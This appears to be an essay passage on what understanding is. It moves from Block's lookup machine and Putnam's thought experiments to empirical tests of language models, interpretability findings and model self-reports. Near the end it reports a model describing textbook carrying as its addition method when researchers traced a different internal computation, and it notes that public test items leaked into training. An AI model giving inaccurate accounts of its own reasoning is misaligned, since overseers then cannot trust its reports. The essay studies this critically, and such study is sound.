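Block thinks this doesn't matter. The claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly is about what intelligence is, so a single imaginable counterexample is enough to refute it. He adds that the limits on storage come from physics, not psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, a table of any size might fit inside a head, and human minds could still work exactly as they do now. He also suspects that programmers could get by with a much smaller machine, for example by using a vocabulary of 850 words and adding some of Weizenbaum's tricks.

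In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation such a machine could manage in the real world. He counted only plausible English, which carries about one bit of information per character. At 200 words a minute and five characters a word, a speaker produces about 17 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the memory the machine needs by about 100,000.

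| Size of the memory | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As big as the universe, ignoring the time signals take to cross it | 37 seconds |
| The best possible size once signals take time | 27 seconds |
| As big as the Earth | 25 seconds |
| A mile in radius, with a more realistic storage density | Less than 6 seconds |

The first three rows assume that one bit fits into a volume far smaller than an atom, which Shieber calls a gross overestimate. If the universe were ten times as old, and so ten times as wide in his calculation, the machine would gain about half a second.

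So anything that talks sensibly for several minutes isn't a machine of this kind, and we can know that without looking inside it. Shieber argues that the test itself can reveal the extra conditions its critics think intelligence requires. According to McDermott, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot say that Turing never meant to define thinking. They say he needed only the claim that whatever does well in his game does in fact think, and a machine that can't exist is not a counterexample to that claim.

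The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a related reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If a compact program passed the test, we would have to explain how something so small could do so much, and the explanation would presumably mention abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this very interesting, but is reluctant to conclude that a program could have a mind *because* it is efficient.

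Although these critics are right about the evidence for understanding, Block's objection to defining it as a capacity stands. A capacity theorist who uses Putnam's hypnotised man to refute the view that understanding is a feeling can't dismiss Block's machine for being absurdly large, because the hypnotised man depends on absurd coincidences.

### What a capacity theorist can say

One reply is to accept that the machine understands, and McDermott makes this more plausible than it sounds. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind, and an automatic procedure works out its reply to every possible input and stores the results, so no team of programmers has to think up the answers. The table is just a faster version of the program, and McDermott argues that if we credit the program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too. He thinks people go wrong by looking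 at the simple lookup step and ignoring the table, much as Searle, according to his critics, looks at the man and ignores the room.

But storing the results of a calculation is different from calculating. A printed table of logarithms contains the results of years of arithmetic, and nobody thinks the book can do arithmetic. Anyone who thinks Block's machine understands has to accept that something can understand jokes, grief and physics by finding matching entries. McDermott admits that almost everyone who hears Block's argument agrees with it.

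A second reply is that understanding requires a way of producing answers that extends to an unlimited range of new cases. Descartes had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* quotes, he calls reason "a universal instrument" and says a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action.

A child who has memorised the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12 has 144 answers and can't answer 13 × 7. A child who has learned long multiplication needs only the products of single digits to multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper. They might get the same marks in a test that stops at 12, but they have different capacities. Block's machine is like the first child with a much longer table, and it can't say anything once its hour is up. *Behaviorism and psychologism* likewise argues that the machine lacks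 intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

Block answers that people run out too, since nobody could get through a conversation lasting 500 years. To say that people could go on if they had unlimited memory and didn't get bored or die, we have to distinguish a person's memory from whatever lets her use language, and a behaviourist isn't entitled to talk about such inner parts. Other capacity theorists can talk about them, but only if they give up the idea that how something works is irrelevant to whether it understands.

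Dennett suggested the more precise condition that the machine must avoid an explosion in the resources it needs as the conversation gets longer. Block objects that human brains may only postpone such an explosion, in which case the condition might exclude us. Block also describes a computer that imitates you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It might avoid the explosion, but he thinks it would arguably be doing physics rather than thinking your thoughts. This example is much less convincing than the lookup machine, because the computer could deal with questions that nobody had considered.

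The third reply is that good answers are only evidence of understanding, and that we can change our minds when we learn how someone produced them, as we do with Jones. Whether understanding is still a capacity on this view depends on why the discovery matters. It can be if the discovery shows that someone can't do what we thought they could. When we learn Jones's trick, for example, we stop expecting him to do well against one grandmaster alone. The same goes for a language model that has memorised the answers to a test.

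Suppose we discover the table inside Block's machine but still expect a sensible reply to everything we might say in the next half hour. If we stop believing that the machine understands, and our only reason is how it produces its replies, we are treating a certain kind of inner process as part of understanding. Block calls this view psychologism. It rules out only processes as crude as looking things up, and doesn't require every mind to work like ours. Block would call Martians intelligent if they wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, even if they processed information quite differently.

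A capacity theorist's best answer seems to combine the second and third replies. Learning about the table matters because it shows that the machine's abilities end where its entries do. This answer deals with every lookup machine that anyone could build, but not with an imaginary one that Block also describes, whose programmers keep adding new branches faster than the conversation can use them. There the capacity theorist has to accept that the machine understands or concede that Block is right. Conceding would make little difference to how we should test real machines, since this one will never exist, but it would mean that understanding isn't simply the capacity to give sensible replies.

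### The super-spartans

Block's machine performs without understanding. Conversely, some people have an ability or a feeling that they never show. Putnam used such cases, with pain as his example, to argue against behaviourism in *Brains and Behavior*.

He imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, groan or sweat when they are in pain. They may mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. After millions of years their children are born with the same self-control, so nobody in the community shows pain involuntarily. They still feel pain and dislike it. If one of them adopted our customs and started to wince, he might tell us that his pains were no worse than before. In a further version, people whom Block calls super-super-spartans lack even the disposition to behave as if they were in pain.

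Putnam concludes that pain normally causes a pattern of behaviour and is not the pattern itself, just as a virus causes the symptoms of polio. When doctors discovered the virus, they decided that some patients who had all the symptoms but not the virus had never had polio.

The corresponding case for understanding would be a spy who knows French and never lets anyone find out. On the capacity view he still understands French, because he could answer in it if he wanted to. The super-spartan is in pain the whole time he hides it, whereas the spy, like Ryle's sleeping man, can know French even when he isn't thinking of any French words. So Putnam's example refutes a behaviourist account of pain but doesn't show that understanding is something felt.

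The spy case does show that a capacity theorist can't define understanding by behaviour alone, because "he could if he wanted to" mentions what the spy wants. Block makes the same point when he distinguishes capacities from dispositions. Someone who plays dumb has the capacity to answer sensibly but isn't disposed to, and we have to mention his inner state to say that he has it. The charge of behaviourism is therefore fair against anyone who defines understanding as a list of responses to stimuli, but not against someone who says it is an ability that a person can choose not to show.

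### Imagining tennis in a brain scanner

Some real patients can't show what they understand. After a severe brain injury, a person may open her eyes but never respond to speech. Doctors have traditionally looked for movement in such patients, and *Can she hear me?* calls it their only reliable stand-in for awareness.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a young woman whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, meaning awake but with no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and at other times walking through her home, while a scanner measured her brain activity. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains that researchers using this method compare a patient's response to each instruction with that of healthy volunteers. The woman's responses matched those of the volunteers.

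*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 353 adults at six centres. Researchers gave them instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" and recorded their brain activity with scanners, electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or both.

| At the bedside | Patients | Followed an instruction in the scanner or on EEG |
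|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Just under half of the 60 patients had been diagnosed with coma or vegetative state. The others showed some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but didn't respond to commands.

In the second row, more than 60 per cent of the people who could visibly follow a command failed to follow one in the scanner or on EEG. The task is demanding, since a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep imagining for minutes at a time. Even some healthy volunteers failed in earlier studies. A patient who fails may therefore still understand a good deal.

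The figure of 25 per cent is also uncertain. The rate ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which used different methods and recruited different patients. Agreement between the scanner and EEG results was seldom better than chance. Bodien and colleagues think the two methods may measure different things, or that patients' awareness may come and go. They set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

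Doctors use the scanner to check whether the patient follows an instruction. They aren't looking for a pattern that is itself understanding. Imagining tennis when asked is a performance, just as doing a sum in one's head is, and the scanner lets other people detect it. Doctors accept it as evidence, as they would a raised hand, because it happens when they ask for it and changes when they ask for something else.

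The review of intensive-care patients distinguishes those who follow commands from those whose brains process speech but who show no evidence of being conscious of it. The anaesthetised patients who were played a podcast belong, at best, to the second group.

Defenders of conscious understanding can accept all of this. Imagining tennis is an experience, and the doctors take the result as evidence that the patient is aware. So these patients show that someone can understand without moving, but not that anyone can understand without consciousness.

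The capacity view also faces a difficulty. A paralysed woman could answer a question if her muscles worked, and we want to say that she can already understand it. But almost anyone could do almost anything after enough changes. Block notes that Jimmy Carter could bear children if surgeons gave him a womb, but it doesn't follow that he has the capacity to do so. Ryle's distinction between John Doe, who can swim, and Richard Roe, who could learn to, helps in the clear cases. Repairing a nerve to the woman's hand would let her use an ability she already has, whereas teaching her French would give her a new one. But if the injury has damaged the parts of her brain that deal with language, it may be unclear whether a treatment would let her use an existing ability or give her a new one.

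### Which abilities make up understanding

So far "the capacity" has been rather vague. The philosopher Alison Hills has made it more precise for understanding why something is so. Suppose a man's house burned down because some old 9-volt batteries sparked in a cardboard box. According to Hills's list, as it applies to this case, if he understands why the house burned down he can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of the fire;
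2. explain it in his own words;
3. conclude, from the information that the batteries were sparking in the box, that the house probably caught fire;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as batteries wrapped in newspaper;
5. give the right explanation when he learns that the house burned down;
6. give the right explanation of a similar fire.

His small daughter has heard only that "old batteries caught fire". She knows, in a sense, why the house burned down, but she can do hardly any of this. Hills thinks abilities like these are probably part of understanding, though she leaves open the possibility that understanding instead gives people the abilities.

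Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The Mark of Understanding*, hold that understanding something means having enough of the abilities appropriate to it in a given context. They don't think any single list of abilities fits every context. For mathematicians, they draw on a list from Jeremy Avigad that includes filling in the details of a proof when a sceptic objects, picking out its key step, and saying what goes wrong if one drops an assumption.

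They have two main arguments against identifying understanding with a mental state. The first is that we can only infer other people's mental states from what they do. Searle would say that this confuses the evidence for a state with the state itself. Their second argument is better. Nobody could say which mental state counts as understanding why the square root of 2 is irrational without first looking at what people in that state can do. And if we met someone who was extremely good at such proofs but had a quite different mental state, we would add her state to the list of acceptable ones rather than say that she didn't understand.

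They also discuss people who memorise answers, and say that such people fall short because there is so much else they can't do, such as put the answer in different words or correct someone else's mistake. The difference between understanding and mere repetition lies "not behind the act, but beyond it". This works well for a student who has crammed for an exam, but less well for Block's machine, which can rephrase and correct as well as anyone for an hour. By their standard, it is hard to deny that the machine understands without appealing to what happens after the hour is up.

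Hills's list may exclude the machine, because for her, drawing a conclusion means believing one thing on the basis of another. The machine can print "Then the house probably caught fire", but it has only found that sentence next to the question. If the machine is excluded for this reason, her third ability already includes a condition on how people arrive at their answers, and her view is closer to Block's than it seems when presented as a list of abilities.

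Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding: not know-how*, accepts that understanding why involves abilities like those on Hills's list. She denies that this makes it a kind of know-how, which is what Ryle took understanding to be. Making a vase on a potter's wheel requires a practical skill that nobody can pick up from watching videos. But someone can understand why the clay has to be in the centre of the wheel without being able to put it there. Sullivan argues that Hills's abilities are the sort people already need for ordinary knowledge of facts:

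- Following an explanation takes the same grasp of language as learning a fact from someone else.
- Explaining why the house burned down is answering a question, as the daughter does when she says whether batteries caused the fire.
- Drawing a conclusion is a judgement, like a detective's judgement that a witness is reliable.
- Dealing with similar cases is nothing extra, because anyone who really knows something would also have got it right if things had been slightly different.

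The last point is the weakest. If the cause had been a faulty toaster, the father would have said so, and his daughter would have believed him and been right. Her knowledge is therefore reliable in the way Sullivan requires. But she still can't say whether batteries wrapped in newspaper are dangerous, because that is a different question from what caused the fire.

Sullivan's conclusion also depends on a narrow idea of know-how as skill in handling physical objects, but Ryle's examples included arguing and making jokes. If Sullivan is right, the capacity theorist has to stop comparing understanding with swimming or pottery, but can still call it an ability. The father, for example, is able to use what he knows about batteries to prevent the next fire, which his daughter can't do.

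## Language models tested on what they can do with a concept

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. It might be able to use what it knows, as the father does, or only repeat it, as his daughter does. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking models to define a concept and then use it.

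### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to rhyme

In one example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it tried to write in that scheme, it used words that don't rhyme. When the researchers asked about them, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and notice the mistake would be very unlikely to make it. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

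They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they did much worse at using the same concept:

| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
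|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent wrong answers in the first row.

In a second test, the models wrote questions, answered them and marked their own answers. One item began with a multiple-choice question about two people who have the same great-grandparents but different grandparents. A Claude model correctly answered that they are second cousins. The researchers then told it to write a related question and answer it. Its question had someone at a family reunion say, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers", and it answered that the two people would be third cousins. When the researchers later showed the model this answer and asked whether it was correct,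 the model judged it incorrect.

The answer was right. The great-grandfathers of the two people at the reunion were brothers, so the two share great-great-grandparents and are third cousins. The model's only mistake was to mark the answer as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a failure too, because someone who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. Across nine models, about 31 per cent of such verdicts were wrong.

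### Why an exam might work only for people

Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to question the practice of giving models exams written for people. Their argument goes like this:

1. There are countless possible ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people fall into only a few of them. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku.
2. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have.
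3. A model may misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does.
4. So a model could answer all of those questions correctly and still not understand haikus.

Ryle's twenty varied sums are probably enough to test a boy, but only because boys who get them all right usually get the next one right too. We can't assume the same about a model until someone has checked.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never gave their test to people. This is a serious gap, because without a human score we can't tell how unusual the models' failures are. The volunteers who couldn't explain zips suggest that human understanding is patchy too. The post also complains that doubling the error rates made the models look worse. It then halves all the figures for using a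 concept, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only those for classifying examples, so the post makes the other failures look half as common as they were.

Some of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. To show it understood this, a model had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs so that exactly a given number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, sometimes without repeating any payoff. Someone who understood the idea perfectly might still make a mistake. Gemini 2.0 failed every game-theory task of this type, but only 18 per cent of the corresponding tasks about psychological biases. This objection doesn't explain the failure to rhyme, though.

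The figures are for models available by early 2025, some of which already contradicted themselves less often than others. GPT-4o rejected its own examples, or accepted its own counterexamples, about 32 per cent of the time. The rate was under 2 per cent for o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers.

### Coloured grids in 2026

The closest thing to a retest uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) added five tasks. The model had to write a program that carries out the rule, say which of five new pairs follow it, make up a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before".

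GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84 to 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles. But the five models in the study passed all five further tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of those puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

These scores are low partly because they require a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 33 per cent of the time. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort, and stronger models had appeared by December. Nobody has measured how many people would pass all five tasks, one of which requires writing a computer program. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid.

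Beger and colleagues also report that models "frequently contradict their own formalized rule". When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its program only about a fifth of the time. This low rate is not very surprising, since a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct rule. It does show that the models weren't consistently applying a rule of their own. But each task began in a fresh session, and a few examples can fit more than one rule, as A's five numbers did, so a model may have inferred a different rule each time.

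Models can also be better at using a concept than at stating it. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), models saw labelled examples and then classified new ones with 67 to 83 per cent accuracy. Applying the rules they stated from the same examples would have given only 50 to 63 per cent. The models resemble Ryle's boy who plays chess well but cannot recite the rules. Testing only definitions would underrate these models, just as it would overrate GPT-4o on rhyme.

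### Memorised answers and altered questions

Nobody could build Block's machine, but a language model can easily store the answers to a published test, which may have only a few hundred questions. Lookup is therefore a practical problem for anybody who tests language models. Beger and colleagues note that developers had trained some leading models on the public ARC puzzles. This may partly explain the models' much lower scores on the new puzzles, although those were probably harder as well.

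Replacing old test questions with new ones doesn't help if the new ones contain the same accidental clues. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how an early model called BERT came close to human performance on a test about arguments. One question asked which statement fitted a case for letting felons vote, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

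The number of possible answers also matters. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, imagines a system that makes a picture of a red circle on the sea by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It can produce only 27 pictures, so it could choose the right one just by matching words to options. A system that can draw any number of different red circles on different seas gives better evidence that it understands the phrase.

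A harder test is to change the facts and see whether the model can reason from the new ones. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes an imaginary world in which quantities in four very different areas of physics all decay at the same rate. Three leading models each tried the test five times and failed every time. Typically, a model named the new rule correctly but then used ordinary physics to calculate the answer. A student who had learned physics by heart might do the same. But 15 attempts aren't many, and a model had to get through several stages to pass.

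Testers can also check for consistency by asking a model to apply the same rule many times. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new grid puzzles with ten test grids each. The model with the highest average solved 63 per cent of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If a model solved grids at random with a 63 per cent success rate, it would solve all ten in only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. So the models seem to have mastered some rules and applied others unreliably. They were fairly small models with published weights, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

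### How many questions are enough

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turn such considerations into a definition. They start from a scope, such as arithmetic for ten-year-olds, and treat it as a very large set of questions, including natural rephrasings, with a probability for each. Someone understands the scope if they meet two conditions:

- their average score over the whole scope is high enough, for example at least 0.7 out of 1;
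- they almost never give a ridiculous answer, for example less than once in 1,000 questions.

"I don't know" is an allowed answer, and it may be the best one when nobody can settle the question, though it would be ridiculous for a question like 1 + 1.

Since nobody can ask every question, testers have to draw a random sample. Suppose they want to be 95 per cent confident that the second condition holds. An agent that gave ridiculous answers exactly once in 1,000 times would get through n questions without one with probability 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 when

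n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the agent would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a single ridiculous answer. The first condition is easier to check, because by a standard inequality, an average of 0.75 on about 600 questions gives the same confidence that the true average is at least 0.7.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that explanations can reduce these numbers. A child who explains that you multiply a whole number by 10 by writing a zero after it has in effect answered thousands of questions. But that is true only if she follows her explanation, and GPT-4o didn't follow its own when it tried to rhyme. Testers would first have to show that a model's explanations are a good guide to its other answers.

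They concluded that the models of 2024 understood only narrow scopes, such as the capitals of countries. Their definition doesn't depend on how an agent arrives at its answers, so Block's imaginary machine would count as understanding whatever it could answer questions about. Their advice to sample widely and look out for absurd mistakes is still sound for real machines.

### Proofs that nobody had written before

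The mathematical results of 2026 are much better evidence than exam scores, because a model can't look up the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The most famous result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found by working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

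Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks that AI has overtaken people in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. Others were less impressed because they couldn't follow the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should be able to grasp and share a proof, and that it isn't enough for a computer to check it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, had already quoted Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

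These complaints are mainly about what *people* understand. Claude may know why the theorem is true even if mathematicians don't. The check in Lean doesn't show that it does, because the check shows only that each step follows from earlier ones. On the capacity view, we would have to ask Claude the questions mathematicians ask each other, such as which step is key and what would go wrong without a certain assumption. The proof itself isn't encouraging. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote in a joking post that he couldn't produce anything readable and that most of the proof was probably unnecessary.

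An earlier result gives better evidence of understanding, because experts have worked through the proof. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). If a graduate student had found such hidden connections between old ideas, her teachers would say that she understood them very well.

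A program can't find proofs by guessing blindly until a checker accepts one, because there are far too many possible proofs, just as there are too many conversations for Block's table. The system must have some way of telling which steps are promising, and that is a real mathematical capacity, even if the system can't explain itself.

This capacity doesn't make models reliable at everything mathematicians do. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he uses them in his research to explain unfamiliar mathematics, find counterexamples and try to prove things, but that they still need a lot of supervision. When one gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself.

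The argument of Mancoridis and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis must understand rhyme. People who can do very hard things can usually do easier ones too, but a model's abilities may be distributed quite differently. It would be just as hasty to conclude from GPT-4o's bad rhymes that a much later model doesn't understand rhyme. To find out whether a particular system understands a concept, we have to test that system on that concept.

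### Seeing and fetching apples

Putnam's talking machine could discuss apples but couldn't recognise or fetch one. Many models now take in pictures, so they can say "There's an apple" because there is one in front of the camera. This gives them a link from things to words, which Putnam's machine lacked.

Putnam also asked for a link from words to actions. A model that operates tools could have a limited form of this link if it wrote that it would order some apples and then ordered them through a shop's website. A model that controlled a robot could fetch them itself. It wouldn't have to be very skilful, since a toddler who often drops her apple can still talk about apples. But success in a simulation might not be enough, because a simulated apple isn't an apple. Fetching one would show that a model can connect words with what it perceives and does, but not that it can find its way around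 a real kitchen.

Understanding some words may take more than a camera and a body. Mitchell and Krakauer mention the argument that a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. If the model lacks that feeling, a better camera or body won't help, and it is in the same position as the colour-blind woman who believes that tomatoes are red. This is a good reason to doubt that the model fully understands "tickle", but hardly a reason to doubt that it understands "prime number".

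### Looking for understanding inside the model

Some researchers try to settle the matter by examining how models produce their answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models are not real-life approximations of Block's machine. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected, and they look for three kinds of understanding inside models.

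In one test of a language model's understanding of a concept, researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model was reading about it in English or another language or looking at a picture. The pattern's strongest responses were only to that bridge, so it wasn't a general pattern for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern affects what the model says.

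The second kind is understanding facts, which requires connections between such patterns, for example between Michael Jordan and basketball. The third is understanding a principle that unites many facts. Beckmann and Queloz cite a phenomenon called grokking, in which a small network may spend a long time apparently just memorising its training examples, then suddenly begin to answer new questions correctly. The network usually becomes simpler inside at the same time, as if it had replaced a long table with a short method.

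Beckmann and Queloz say that memorised fragments and crude shortcuts remain in models alongside the better methods. This mix may help explain why a model can do something impressive and then make a silly mistake. A model's internal structures also needn't match human concepts. Mondorf and colleagues found that models grouped grid puzzles by what happens to the shapes, such as moving or recolouring them, rather than by ideas such as inside and outside.

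This kind of evidence is useful on the capacity view because a short general method will probably work on questions nobody has asked yet, whereas a table won't. But it can't replace tests. Researchers identified the bridge pattern by seeing when it became active and what the model said when they changed it. Wittgenstein similarly pointed out that nobody decides whether the child knows the alphabet by examining her brain.

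### Being answerable for what one says

Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein think that all these tests measure the wrong thing. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that words have meaning only within practices that people share, and that a model doesn't take part in these practices as people do. When a man tells his neighbour that a mushroom is safe to eat, he commits himself to that claim, so she can ask for his reasons and will hold him responsible if she falls ill. When a chatbot produces the same sentence, people still judge whether it is correct, but only people answer for the consequences.

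On this view, a model lacks a position in a practice, and better performance can't give it one. Fenoglio writes, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

This is a good account of responsibility but a less convincing one of understanding. If a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, it makes sense to blame the hospital or the company rather than the chatbot. But a woman who has studied medicine and has no licence may understand a drug better than the doctor who prescribes it, even though she can't take responsibility for the prescription. Fenoglio could reply that she still answers for what she says in ordinary life, which no model does. But when we ask whether she understands the drug, we want to know whether she can say what it does, which patients shouldn't take it and what to do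 after an overdose, rather than who would be to blame for a mistake.

Wittgenstein gives some support to both sides. He thought that B is entitled to say "Now I can go on" partly because of his schooling, and that nobody could be right or wrong about a series if people had no practice of continuing one. A model has no such schooling, although people correct it in training and users challenge its answers. But Wittgenstein also judged whether the pupil had understood by what he wrote next, and a model can also continue the series with 41, 55, 71.

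## Language models that report on their own understanding

People can ask a model whether it understands instead of testing it. In a 2024 exchange described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese room, ChatGPT said that it understood English words, and it could explain the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". But when asked about Searle, it agreed that his argument applied to systems like itself and said that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense".

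The entry points out that the two answers are inconsistent and that ChatGPT failed to notice. Both could be true if the first was about using English and the second about having the experiences people have. A more likely explanation is that each answer resembles what people write in that context. People usually say yes when asked whether they understand English, and people who write about Searle often say that computers understand nothing.

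Chatbots go through further training, in which developers reward the answers they prefer. If the developers prefer modest answers about the chatbot's own mind, the chatbot will learn to give them. Neither kind of training makes the chatbot's answer depend on whether it understands.

A statement is good evidence only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it had it been false. A company's recorded message says "Your call is important to us" whether or not the company cares. ChatGPT's first answer may well be true, but ChatGPT would probably have given it even if its English had been much worse.

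### What a report of understanding could be about

A report about one's own understanding could be any of these:

- **A forecast of success**, such as "I can answer questions about inflation". Testers can compare it with the answers that follow.
- **An account of how one reached an answer**, such as "I carried the one". Researchers can compare it with what happened inside the model, as far as they can inspect it.
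- **A claim to feel understanding**, such as "It seems clear to me". Nobody has a test for this that everyone accepts.

"I understand" could be a forecast or a claim about a feeling. On the capacity view, it is mainly a forecast, like B's "Now I can go on".

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's account of its own arithmetic with what they found inside it. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, where the researchers worked. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and traced how some features affected others. When the model added 36 and 59, it worked along two paths at once:

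1. One path was approximate. It treated the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrived at a total near 92.
2. The other path dealt only with the last digits. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the total ends in 5. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.
3. The two results together gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

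The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it correctly explains why the answer is 95. But it doesn't describe the two paths the researchers had found, which they found again when they traced the answer in this longer conversation.

Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced the right answers. Nothing required its explanations to match the way it adds.

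The model didn't accurately explain how it added, but this doesn't show that it failed to understand addition. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also became active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the year of a journal volume. In the journal example, researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model could use the same arithmetic in very different contexts, which is good evidence of understanding on the capacity view.

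A more charitable reading is that the model described the standard method because that is what teachers want to see when they ask "How did you get that?" A woman who added 36 and 60 and took away 1 might also describe carrying if she thought the teacher wanted that. She could correct herself if pressed, but one short question doesn't show whether the model could have.

The tracing is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues studied a simplified substitute for the model and got satisfying results for only about a quarter of their prompts. Anthropic says that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation. The model may have used steps that the tracing missed, but the researchers found no sign of the carrying it described.

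### Identical stockings and switched photographs

People also misreport the causes of what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

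Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, without observing the real one. In support, they found that outsiders who knew only the circumstances tended to suggest the same causes as the people who had experienced them.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of these switches. When they missed a switch, they defended a choice they hadn't made. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

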